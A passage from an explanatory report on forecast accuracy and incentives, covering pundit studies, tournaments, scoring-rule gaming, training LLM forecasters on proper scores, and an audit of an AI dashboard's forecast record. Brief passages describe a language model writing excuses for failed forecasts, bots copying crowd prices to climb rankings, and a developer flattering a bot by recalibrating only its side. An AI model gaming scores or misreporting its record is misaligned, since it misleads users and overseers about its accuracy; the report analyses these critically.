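| Lindsey Graham, politician | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 |
| Cal Thomas, columnist | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 |
| All 26 people | 229 | 130 | 77 | 2.3 |

Donaldson and colleagues concluded that six people did significantly better than a coin toss, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 had made too few predictions to tell. The college publicised the study as Hamilton College's *Pundits as Accurate as Coin Toss According to Study*. (A summary quoted by hmelman (2012), in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, mentions 472 predictions, but the study's tables contain 436.)

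The tables don't support that headline. The group was right 64% of the time when hedges are left out. The figure drops to 53% only if every hedge counts as a miss, as it did in the students' significance test. That is why the study lists George Will as significantly worse than a coin flip even though he was right more often than wrong. Without the hedges, an ordinary two-sided test finds seven people better than a coin flip and two worse, Graham and Thomas.

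But 64% may also overstate forecasting skill. Many of the predictions were easy, as the students acknowledge. One of David Brooks's correct predictions was that the government would introduce economic oversight after the financial crisis. A coin flip is a poor benchmark for such a prediction, and the study doesn't compare the pundits with opinion polls or with a rule that predicts no change.

The study also covers a single election, which the Democrats won. Pelosi and other Democrats earned points by predicting victory for their own side. Graham predicted in several different ways that his friend John McCain would win, so one mistake counted many times. Liberals remained more accurate when the students left out predictions about the November election, but the students were reluctant to generalise from one period. They also found that people with law degrees did worse, but with about 30 variables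 in the main analysis, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

The study also can't measure calibration, because it judges certainty from language. A commentator who says that a candidate "will" win may privately mean 80%, and the score gives "will" and "probably will" the same credit. Firm wording was more common than moderate wording, especially among politicians and longer-serving journalists. This fits the idea that media work rewards certainty, though it could just be how people talk on television.

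Erika Mouynes's count of year-ahead outlooks is more recent and covers a longer period, but it grades institutions, not individual pundits.

### Why an honest probability can cost a reputation

Economists have studied forecasters who care about looking well informed. In the model of Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), the forecaster faces no direct penalty for sending a misleading message, but the audience later compares the message with what happened. A simplified version of the model shows how wanting to look well informed can suppress information.

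Suppose everyone gives a prime minister an 80% chance of surviving a confidence vote. Half of commentators have contacts whose tips are right 90% of the time. The other half have contacts whose tips are right only half the time, and nobody knows which commentators have the better contacts. One commentator hears from a contact that the prime minister will fall. Tips are right 70% of the time on average, so the chance of a fall rises from 20% to 37%.

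If the audience expects commentators to repeat their tips, a correct call raises the probability that the commentator who made it has good contacts from 50% to 64%, and a wrong call lowers it to 17%.

| Public call | Reputation if she falls | Reputation if she survives | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She will fall" | 64% | 17% | 34% |
| "She will survive" | 17% | 64% | 47% |

The commentator does better by agreeing with everyone else and not revealing the tip. Once the audience realises this, it learns nothing from the commentator's predictions. Under the Brier score, by contrast, the commentator does best by reporting 37%, which gives the audience the full benefit of the tip.

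If the vote had looked like a toss-up, the tip would have raised the chance of a fall to 70%. Repeating the tip would then have given an expected reputation of 50%, compared with 31% for contradicting it, so honesty would have been the better strategy. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this prediction in a laboratory and found that people did report more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The pressure to conform is therefore greatest when most people already agree, which is also when a dissenting forecast would be most useful.

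In 1990, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described another reason to conform. Well-informed people tend to notice the same things, so an investment manager looks more foolish when wrong alone than when wrong along with everyone else, which can pass for bad luck. A manager can therefore protect a reputation by copying others, even when private information points the other way.

Competition for attention can push forecasters in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 commentators all give an incumbent an 80% chance of re-election, and those who call the result correctly share the publicity equally. If all 20 predict a win, each can expect 4% of the publicity (0.8 ÷ 20). Someone who predicts an upset alone can expect 20%, despite thinking the prediction is probably wrong.

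More commentators will switch until four of the 20 predict an upset, at which point either call yields 5%. The panel as a whole then reflects the true odds, although no member has stated them. Viewers who see only one of the four get a badly misleading forecast.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine reputation, competition and bias in a single framework. Which of these pressures is strongest depends on how much a forecaster has to lose, so an unknown forecaster has more reason than an established one to risk a forecast far from the consensus.

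### Which pressures reach an automated system

Software has no career to protect, and a saved forecast, unlike a memory, won't change if the operator can't edit it. But a language model asked to review a failed forecast could easily write excuses, such as that a predicted coup had nearly happened or was still coming.

The operator has most of the pundit's other incentives. An operator that sells subscriptions may prefer forecasts close to the market price, because customers will probably forgive an error that everyone made. Several operators may also build on the same language model and so make the same mistakes, which spreads the blame further. It is hard to tell from a track record whether forecasts stay close to the market price to avoid blame or because the price is accurate.

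An operator that depends on attention can exaggerate without changing any forecast, because it chooses which ones to show. Suppose a well-calibrated system makes 500 forecasts a day and its front page has room for ten. If the operator picks the highest probabilities of war and disaster, each forecast is still sound, but readers will think the world is more dangerous than it is.

Picking the forecasts that differ most from market prices does more damage. Suppose a system's forecast deserves a third of the weight when averaged with the market price, roughly as Bridgewater's did. If the system gives a coup a 70% chance and the market gives it 40%, the best estimate is 50%. Forecasts chosen this way would be about 20 percentage points too high, though they make good headlines, such as "AI sees a coup that markets are missing." An auditor could detect the bias by scoring front-page forecasts separately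 from the rest.

A company can also play the role of all 20 commentators itself. It can run an optimistic bot and a pessimistic one at little cost, then publicize whichever turns out to be right.

Audience preferences may also affect the model itself. Developers train most chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer an answer that sounds sure. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration on a set of exam questions was good before this stage of training and noticeably worse after it. But such training doesn't always produce overconfidence, since language models hedge heavily when they forecast world events.

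The strength of these pressures depends on who uses the forecasts. A hedge fund that trades on a bad forecast will soon know how much money it lost, but a casual reader of a free dashboard will probably have forgotten the forecast by its deadline, much as television viewers do.

Tetlock and Gardner point out that a famous pundit has little reason to enter a forecasting tournament against ordinary people, because everyone expects the pundit to win and there is a good chance of losing. Startups such as Preseen and Cassi, by contrast, have had little reputation to lose and a lot to gain from a high ranking. That incentive will weaken if they become famous, so they may not keep competing in public.

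## Whether forecasting for a score produces calibration or gaming

Television commentators can stay vague and overconfident because few people check their predictions. Since 2011, thousands of volunteers and, more recently, hundreds of bots have forecast world events under rules that score every answer. Many have become very accurate, but some have found ways to climb the rankings without forecasting any better.

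### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, won. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, about 1,600 pre-selected people took part in the first two years, and each had to forecast at least 25 of several hundred questions.

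The researchers gave everyone Brier scores so they could compare ways of organising forecasters. They randomly assigned some people to a short course on probability, and had some work alone and others in online teams. At the end of each year, the project named the best 2% superforecasters and put them into elite teams.

Tetlock later reported that the course, which took about an hour, improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. People who reached the top 2% in the first year became about 50% more accurate after joining an elite team. In The Penn Gazette's *Getting It Righter*, Mellers compares teamwork among superforecasters to "a steroid injection".

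The 50% gain is striking because people picked for one exceptional year usually do worse the next, when their good luck doesn't repeat. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. But the project didn't assign people to elite teams at random, so the gain could have come from having better teammates or from trying harder after receiving the title.

By Tetlock's account, the project's combined forecasts beat those of an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. Part of the margin came from statistical adjustments that gave more weight to people with good scores and moved the combined forecast away from 50%.

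The forecasters were also well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and Minster, 2017) found that they were overconfident by only about three percentage points over three years, and that training reduced the error. The experts in Tetlock's earlier study, who had no leaderboard, were wrong about 27% of the time when they called an outcome a "sure thing".

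*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) compared tournament forecasters who traded in a prediction market with others who stated probabilities directly. The two methods were statistically tied, but small elite groups beat larger ordinary ones under both, so choosing the right people seems to have mattered more than how they expressed their forecasts.

Everyone in the main experiments received scores, so the experiments can't show the effect of scoring alone. But the tournament's organisers needed those scores to identify the best 2% of forecasters and to learn that an hour of training improved accuracy.

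### A million resolved questions

The psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a much larger test of calibration in *PNAS* in October 2026. *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), a Russian-language news report, gives the total as 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and 12 subject areas. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the main result from the paper's abstract, that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time.

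The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, before much of the relevant information had appeared. They became more accurate later, mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen. A reader can therefore take an early 20% about as literally as a late one, although late forecasts will include fewer 20%s and more probabilities near 0% or 100%.

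Good calibration overall can hide large errors on particular subjects. Gilead's team found that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of events involving elections.

| Subject | Forecasts at 30% | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Elections | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
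| Both together | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

The platform looks perfectly calibrated, but its conflict forecasts are 50% too high. An automated system that blends in market prices would carry this error into its warnings about wars. The operator could correct for it, but only by checking each subject separately.

The direction of the bias also depends on how a platform words its questions. A forecaster who overestimates the chance that a ceasefire will collapse also underestimates the chance that it will hold. An operator should therefore check whether a new question resembles the ones in the study before lowering a market's forecast about a conflict.

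The sample is also smaller than it looks, because a single election can produce dozens of contracts that depend on the same outcome. Crowds may be poorly suited to forecasting some subjects. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) point out in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that traders are self-selected and typically lack epidemiological expertise.

The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggests that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious. It calls the probabilities informative but adds that this doesn't mean certainty about individual events.

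All four platforms reward accuracy, Polymarket and Kalshi with real money, Manifold with play money and Metaculus with points. The study is therefore good evidence that crowds rewarded for accuracy can produce calibrated forecasts. But it has no unrewarded comparison group, and it doesn't show that each participant was honest.

A crowd's forecast can improve when its members exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and colleagues in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. This is probably because everyone's forecast reflects the same public information, which outweighs what each person knows privately, and exaggeration gives the private information more weight. The paper adds that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform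 simple averages and can make good use of honest forecasts. When a reader sees only one system's forecast, there are no other forecasts to offset its exaggeration.

### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

The Brier score rewards honesty when a forecaster wants the best average score. Most contests reward the best rank, and achieving that can require a different strategy.

Suppose the ten events in a forecasting contest will all happen if the opposition wins a toss-up election, and none will happen if it loses. An honest forecaster gives each event a 50% chance, while a gambler gives each one 100%.

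| Forecast on all ten questions | Brier score if the opposition wins | Brier score if it loses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 51% | 0.2401 | 0.2601 | 0.2501 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The gambler's expected score is twice an honest forecaster's, which is worse because lower scores are better. But if everyone else is honest, the gambler has a 50% chance of finishing first. If a second gambler bets on the other side, one of the two will always finish first.

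A very small exaggeration is enough to gain this advantage. Against honest rivals, someone who says 51% also comes first half the time and loses only 0.0001 in expected score. A rival can then beat the 51% by saying 52%, so competition pushes everyone towards the extremes.

Gambling is less likely to succeed when questions are unrelated. With ten independent toss-ups, someone who guesses each with complete certainty must get at least eight right to beat an honest forecaster's score of 0.25, and the chance of that is about 5%. With 50 toss-ups, it is about one in 6,500. However, if 100 people guess this way in the ten-question contest, at least one will almost certainly beat every honest entrant.

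Contests can therefore reduce the problem by asking more questions and avoiding groups that share a cause.

Economists have studied the same incentive when forecasters disagree. In Witkowski and colleagues' example, one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and her rival gives it 90%. If both report honestly, she wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

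In 2007, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler modelled a contest between two forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about a bonus for finishing first. Lichtendahl and Winkler found that the winning strategy differs from the more accurate one, and that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Some contestants plan this way. Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, runs an annual competition to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that his software modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with "the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues object that the effort spent predicting competitors could have been spent predicting the event.

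The Good Judgment Project had a milder version of the problem. Only forecasters who finished in the top 2% earned the title of superforecaster and free travel to a conference. The project's good calibration suggests that few people gambled heavily, perhaps because a year-long tournament with many questions makes gambling a poor strategy.

### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Forecasters can also improve their rank without misstating any probability. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that an average Brier score rewards people for avoiding hard questions. A forecaster with an average of 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. With an average of 0.09, stating any probability between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen it, because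 even the better outcome adds a penalty of more than 0.09.

Comparing each forecast with the crowd's doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. That is far less than a good forecaster's usual lead, so a perfect forecast lowers the forecaster's average lead.

Adding up scores instead of averaging them encourages people to answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 50% and 90%, and a third copies their average of 70%.

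| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared gap of the first two | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Squared gap of the copier | 0.09 | 0.49 |

In this example, the forecaster who copies the others' average forecast beats their average score by 0.04 whichever way the question resolves. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the average never scores worse than the others do on average, and scores better whenever they disagree with each other. Lawsen, who was among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus at the time, thought that a newcomer who copied the community's forecast on every question could reach the top 100 within months. Metaculus has since replaced the points system they criticised, but any system that adds up scores measured against other people's average still gives forecasters some incentive to copy.

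Copying takes a bot almost no effort, and several language models copied the market prices on ForecastBench. *The copier line* reports that those prices are already ten days old when forecasts are due.

Sempere and Lawsen describe another problem that matters more for software than for people. A forecaster could open many accounts and enter bad forecasts with them, which would lower the average that the main account has to beat. Running fifty bad bots takes little effort, so anyone who runs a scoreboard that grades on relative performance needs to know who owns each account.

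Competition also rewards secrecy and sometimes deception. In July 2017 an unknown polling firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll that had the singer Kid Rock beating Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and finished the day at 70. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted to fool the press and possibly profit from the market. The firm denied this. Software that reads thousands of news items a day could easily treat such a poll as reliable.

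Badly designed scores can distort forecasts even when nobody is competing. Sempere and Lawsen prove that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used an improper scoring rule, and that a forecaster could sometimes gain by greatly overstating a probability. Averaging daily scores is one way this can happen.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign today and no chance after that. The question stays open for ten days but closes early if the minister resigns. If the minister resigns today, today's forecast is the whole score. If not, the site averages it with nine correct forecasts of 0%, so it counts for a tenth. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by forecasting about 53% today instead of 10%. Counting wars ten times as heavily as peaceful outcomes distorts forecasts in the same way. A site can prevent this by treating the days after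 an early resignation as correct forecasts and always dividing by ten.

### A lottery that favours the better forecaster

An organiser could avoid the contest problem by paying everyone according to a proper score. Few do because, according to Witkowski and colleagues, a single large prize is cheaper to administer and attracts far more attention than many small payments, as Netflix found when it offered $1 million for better film recommendations.

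They also prove that no deterministic rule for picking a winner can always make honesty the strictly best strategy. A small change to a forecast often doesn't change the winner, so a forecaster sometimes has nothing to lose by making it. They propose choosing the winner by a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning.

For a single question, each forecaster's score is 1 minus the squared gap. With *n* forecasters, the chance of winning is

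(1 + own score − average score of the others) ÷ *n*

The chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she can improve her chance of winning only by improving her own expected score, which requires an honest forecast. The table shows the lottery for the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90%, with her own estimate of her chance of winning.

| What she reports | Best score wins | Lottery |
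|---|---|---|
| 80%, her real belief | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95%, an exaggeration | 80% | 49.4% |

The lottery makes honesty the better strategy, but its result is close to random. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for contests with many unrelated questions. It holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

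This could take a very long time. If one forecaster's Brier score is better than a single rival's by 0.02 on average, the better forecaster has a 51% chance of winning each lottery and would need about 6,800 unrelated questions to have a 95% chance of the prize. The method also assumes that outcomes are independent, which isn't true of ten questions about the same election.

Metaculus has typically divided a tournament's prizes among many forecasters in proportion to the square of each one's total peer score, with nothing for a negative total. This formula still favours risk, because a guaranteed total of 100 earns 10,000 shares, while an even chance of 0 or 200 earns 20,000 on average.

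A company that sells forecasts often competes mainly for the right to advertise a first place, which no organiser can award by lottery. Readers can weaken the incentive to game the contest by ignoring ranks and asking for the average score over many questions.

### Training a model on its score

A person may ignore a bad Brier score, but developers can use the same score to adjust a language model automatically. The choice of scoring rule then helps determine how the model learns to forecast.

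*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five proper scores used this way. Tetlock is one of the researchers, and three of the others work at Lightning Rod Labs, which trains forecasting models. The team collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and used 7,076 for training and 965 for the final test. For each question, the model saw only news from before the forecast date.

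Turtel and colleagues started with GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download and modify. During training, the model answered each question eight times. The software scored every answer once it had the outcome, then made the model more likely to reason in ways that had led to better-than-average scores. They ran this process separately for each scoring rule and kept the other settings the same.

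The scoring rules tested were the Brier, log and spherical scores, plus two rules that concentrate on part of the probability range. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to those near 50%. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands. The discrimination figure is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't.

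| Score used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average length of answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
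| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Every trained model had a better Brier score than the original. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting that probability would have scored 0.204. The original model improved on this by 9%, and the best of the trained models improved on it by 19%.

The gains don't look like gaming. The log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, but each also improved on the other's measure. Both also improved in discrimination, though less than in calibration. A model that had only learned to exploit one scoring formula would probably not have improved on all of these measures.

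All five rules reward an honest probability, but they produced different forecasters because training uses only a limited number of outcomes and the rules penalize particular mistakes very differently. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for reporting 10% when the right answer is 2% is about 4,000 times smaller than the penalty for reporting 58% when the right answer is 50%. A model trained on Beta(8,8) therefore gets almost no guidance about rare events, and its calibration was by far the worst of the five.

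The log-trained and Brier-trained models had nearly identical Brier scores, but seemingly for different reasons. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that the log-trained model's forecasts contained less random variation, while the Brier-trained model extracted more useful information from the news. Averaging several runs can remove much of the random variation, so the Brier-trained model might suit a system that averages its forecasts. The log-trained model would be safer for a service that publishes the first answer it gets.

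Those comparisons are tentative because Turtel and colleagues used one base model and trained most versions only once. When they repeated the log and Brier training three times, small differences in overall accuracy changed from run to run, but the contrast between less variation and more information remained. Some versions also wrote much longer answers, using more computing power, which makes it harder to attribute the differences to the scoring rule alone.

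Training can create the wrong incentive even with a proper score. The software subtracts the eight attempts' average score from each attempt's score, which is harmless because the amount is the same for all of them. The usual version of the method then divides the result by how widely the eight scores vary. Turtel and colleagues left out this step to preserve the incentive for honesty.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model's attempts are 9% and 11%. If the event doesn't happen, the 9% attempt's squared gap is smaller by 0.004. If it does happen, the 11% attempt's is smaller by 0.036. The second difference is nine times as large but occurs one-ninth as often, so the two balance and the model stays near 10%. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size. The 9% attempt then gains in nine cases out of ten and loses the same amount in the tenth, so training pushes the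 forecast towards 0%. Rewarding only the best of the eight attempts would also teach the model to gamble, as winner-take-all prizes do with people.

A developer can also pick a target that only resembles accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of experiments by Metaculus, describes how software rewrote a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to keep the model's forecasts close to those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt succeeded on that measure, but in a live tournament it earned 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original prompt, over about 350 questions. The community's forecasts may have been out of date, which could explain the lower score.

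### Recalibrating and capping probabilities

Many developers adjust a bot's probabilities after the language model produces them. The most common method, Platt scaling, uses past results to find a formula that would have made earlier forecasts better calibrated. A simple version raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1), while a forecast of 50% does not change.

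Metaculus found that Platt scaling, a few lines of arithmetic that Bridgewater's system also uses as its last step, improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions in the first half of 2025. On ForecastBench that year, the best language models were improving by about the same amount annually, though its questions were different.

Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it doesn't improve discrimination. It still helps readers, because a forecast of 80% is misleading when such events happen 89% of the time. The adjustment also reflects something the developer has learned from the record, which is that the model hedges too much.

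Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities using a formula fitted to past outcomes, makes a comparison misleading when only one side gets it. In 2024 the developers of a bot called 539 reported that it was more accurate than the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions. Its Brier score was 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The bot was behind until the developers applied an adjustment that they hadn't applied to the crowd. The Metaculus review adds that the result didn't hold up on another set of questions. A developer who fits the formula on the test questions will also get a flattering score, because the fitting uses the answers to those questions.

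An even simpler method is capping, which keeps a bot's forecasts within set limits, for example between 1% and 99%. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, 38% of the prize winners used a cap, including 47% of the top 15. Among the winners, capping correlated with tournament score at 0.48. The survey covered many features of a small number of bots, so it doesn't establish that capping caused the better scores, but there is a good reason to think it helps.

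Suppose a bot says 99.9% when it seems to have found a clear answer, but misreads one such question in 100. The events then happen only 99% of the time. Capping its forecasts at 99% lowers the average log penalty from 0.070 to 0.056. Here the cap improves calibration, because it allows for the bot's own mistakes as well as uncertainty about the world.

Many winners used caps, which also suggests that gambling isn't the best strategy in a tournament with hundreds of questions. A bot that states extreme probabilities to finish first will eventually make a confident mistake, and the log score penalizes that mistake heavily. Under the Brier score, the cap in this example would improve the average by only 0.00008, so few developers would bother with it.

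A cap that works well in a tournament can mislead readers. Suppose a public dashboard tracks 200 possible wars and the system gives each a 0.01% chance of starting this month. With a floor of 1%, the dashboard implies that about two of them will start this month, while the system's own estimates add up to 0.02. The dashboard would also still show 1% for a war whose real risk had risen fiftyfold. To avoid this, an operator could apply the cap only when the software has low confidence in its interpretation of the question, or publish the probability both before and after the adjustment.

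## How a published record can mislead and how to audit it

On 22 July 2026, World Monitor, the public dashboard of world events, published a scorecard of its AI forecasts. It had scored 32 forecasts from the previous 180 days and reported a Brier score of 0.202, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Habib, the dashboard's founder, also published the unflattering results, including three questions on which a prediction market had done better. On 7 October, World Monitor withdrew the figures because an audit had found errors in the scoring.

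Few operators have revealed as much about how they score themselves, so the case shows how a record can go wrong without anyone trying to cheat. The withdrawn figures can't be used to judge the system's skill, but they show what a careful reader could have noticed in July and what only someone with access to the software could have found.

### Reading the July scorecard

The scorecard grouped the 32 forecasts by their stated probability.

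| Forecast range | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 8% | 0 of 4 |
| 10–20% | 11% | 0 of 2 |
| 30–40% | 33% | 1 of 4 |
| 40–50% | 43% | 2 of 9 |
| 50–60% | 54% | 1 of 8 |
| 60–70% | 62% | 1 of 5 |

Always forecasting 50% was too easy a baseline to beat, because only five of the 32 events (16%) happened. Giving every event a 16% chance would have scored 0.132, far better than the system. Nobody could have known that percentage in advance, but most questions drawn from the news resolve "no", and even a flat guess of 25% would have scored 0.141.

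The larger problem was the number of voids. World Monitor had resolved 124 forecasts and voided 92 of them, so the score described only about a quarter of the record. If each voided forecast could have scored anything from 0 to 1, the average for all 124 lies somewhere between 0.05 and 0.79:

(32 × 0.202 + 92 × 0) ÷ 124 = 0.05

(32 × 0.202 + 92 × 1) ÷ 124 = 0.79

An operator can narrow this range by publishing the probability attached to each voided forecast. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. If all 92 voided forecasts had been at 40%, the average would lie between 0.17 and 0.32.

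### What the audit found

WorldMonitor's *AI Forecasts* page now describes the faults in detail. The most damaging was a simple programming error. The software resolved forecasts about cyberattacks and infrastructure failures by counting events in two data feeds. Both feeds wrapped their records in an outer layer that the software didn't open, so it counted zero events and resolved the forecasts as "no".

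Cyber and infrastructure accounted for 22 of the 32 scored forecasts. If all 22 were automatically resolved as "no", their Brier scores measured only how low the forecasts were. That would explain why cyber looked like the system's best subject, with a score of 0.111, and infrastructure its worst, with 0.286. When every outcome is "no", those scores correspond to typical forecasts of about 33% and 53%.

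The same error could explain much of the system's apparent overconfidence. Events with forecasts between 40% and 70% happened only 18% of the time, and Habib made this a target for improvement. A developer who lowered the forecasts in response might have been compensating for the error.

Other forecasts had no data feed to settle them, so two LLMs decided the outcomes and cited archived news articles as evidence. The audit covered 27 of their yes-or-no verdicts. In 14 cases the cited articles didn't support the verdict, and one more verdict was probably wrong. The software had chosen articles by matching the standard wording of the question rather than its subject, and had included articles from after the deadline. Nobody could redo the verdicts properly because the archive keeps articles for only about two weeks, so World Monitor voided all 27.

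The hourly refresh caused further errors. The software processed the same forecast many times, and sometimes reopened a question it had already resolved and scored it again. It also replaced the first published probability with the latest one, which broke the rule Habib had announced.

A forecast's outcome could also depend on when the daily check ran. One cyber feed listed each threat for less than a day. For one forecast, the feed contained 112 threats an hour after the deadline and none 18 hours after it.

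Some of WorldMonitor's forecasts were almost certain to come true. The software predicted that GPS interference would persist in certain shipping zones, and counted a forecast as correct if at least three cells on a map still showed interference a week later. In the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Persian Gulf and the eastern Mediterranean, the number of affected cells never fell below 28 in 120 days of data. WorldMonitor now makes this forecast only for zones with nine affected cells or fewer, where interference persisted in 32 of 55 cases.

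By 8 October, after the corrections, World Monitor had voided 356 of its 375 resolved forecasts, or 95%. A combined void rate of 71% had looked better because it included 126 test bets that users never saw, and the company had voided none of those. The company also found that it had attributed some voids to missing data when the data existed but its own software had failed to read it.

World Monitor could trace these faults because it had kept the forecasts, outcomes and evidence. It now stores the original version of each result next to the corrected one so reviewers can see what changed. An operator that kept only a running average could not have told which outcomes were wrong.

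### How wrong outcomes distort a score

Even random mistakes in resolving forecasts affect some forecasters more than others. If a forecaster states the correct probability *p* and a share *e* of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + e(1 − 2p)²

The table applies the formula to an error rate of 4%.

| Correct forecast | Expected score with no errors | Expected score with 4% errors |
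|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.048 |

The errors barely affect a cautious forecaster's score, but they make an excellent forecaster of near-certain events look almost five times worse. They also narrow the measured gap between good and mediocre systems.

Mistakes that all go one way are more dangerous because a forecasting system can benefit from them. World Monitor's faulty software would have given a perfect score to a program that assigned every cyber and infrastructure event a 0% chance. An auditor can look for such mistakes by checking whether any subject has produced only one kind of outcome, as cyber had.

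Checking a sample by hand gives only a limited guarantee. If an auditor checks 100 outcomes at random and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a record with that rate would pass such a check about 5% of the time. It therefore makes sense to add a second sample of the cases that would affect the score most, such as confident misses.

### Why backtests flatter forecasters

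A system left with 19 scored forecasts could need many months to build a useful record. A developer can instead get thousands of scores in a day by running a backtest, in which the system "predicts" events that have already happened, with the later news hidden from it. But Paleka and colleagues found that information about the outcomes can leak into a backtest in several ways.

When a model is tested on past questions, the fact that a question has been settled can reveal its answer. Suppose a developer in 2025 tested a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If the model had the current date and the information that every test question was settled, it could deduce that the answer was "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 can be settled by 2024 only if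 the answer is "yes".

At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had this kind of early "yes" outcome. At least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, were trivial for a similar reason. A developer can avoid the problem by using only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have other giveaways. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. News-based questions can also miss important surprises. If a company closes in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it, so software that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about the company's revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced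 that question and got it badly wrong.

Search engines are another source of leaks. Developers usually limit searches to pages published before the forecast date, but publishers update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the months before the award. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

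The order of search results can reveal later events even when nobody has altered the pages themselves. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID pandemic. The search engine's ranking of old pages evidently reflected the interest that later events had created in them.

Filtering out pages that mention later events can still leave a backtest easier than the original task. If an article first pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, deleting the corrected page also removes the misleading report that a forecaster would have read at the time.

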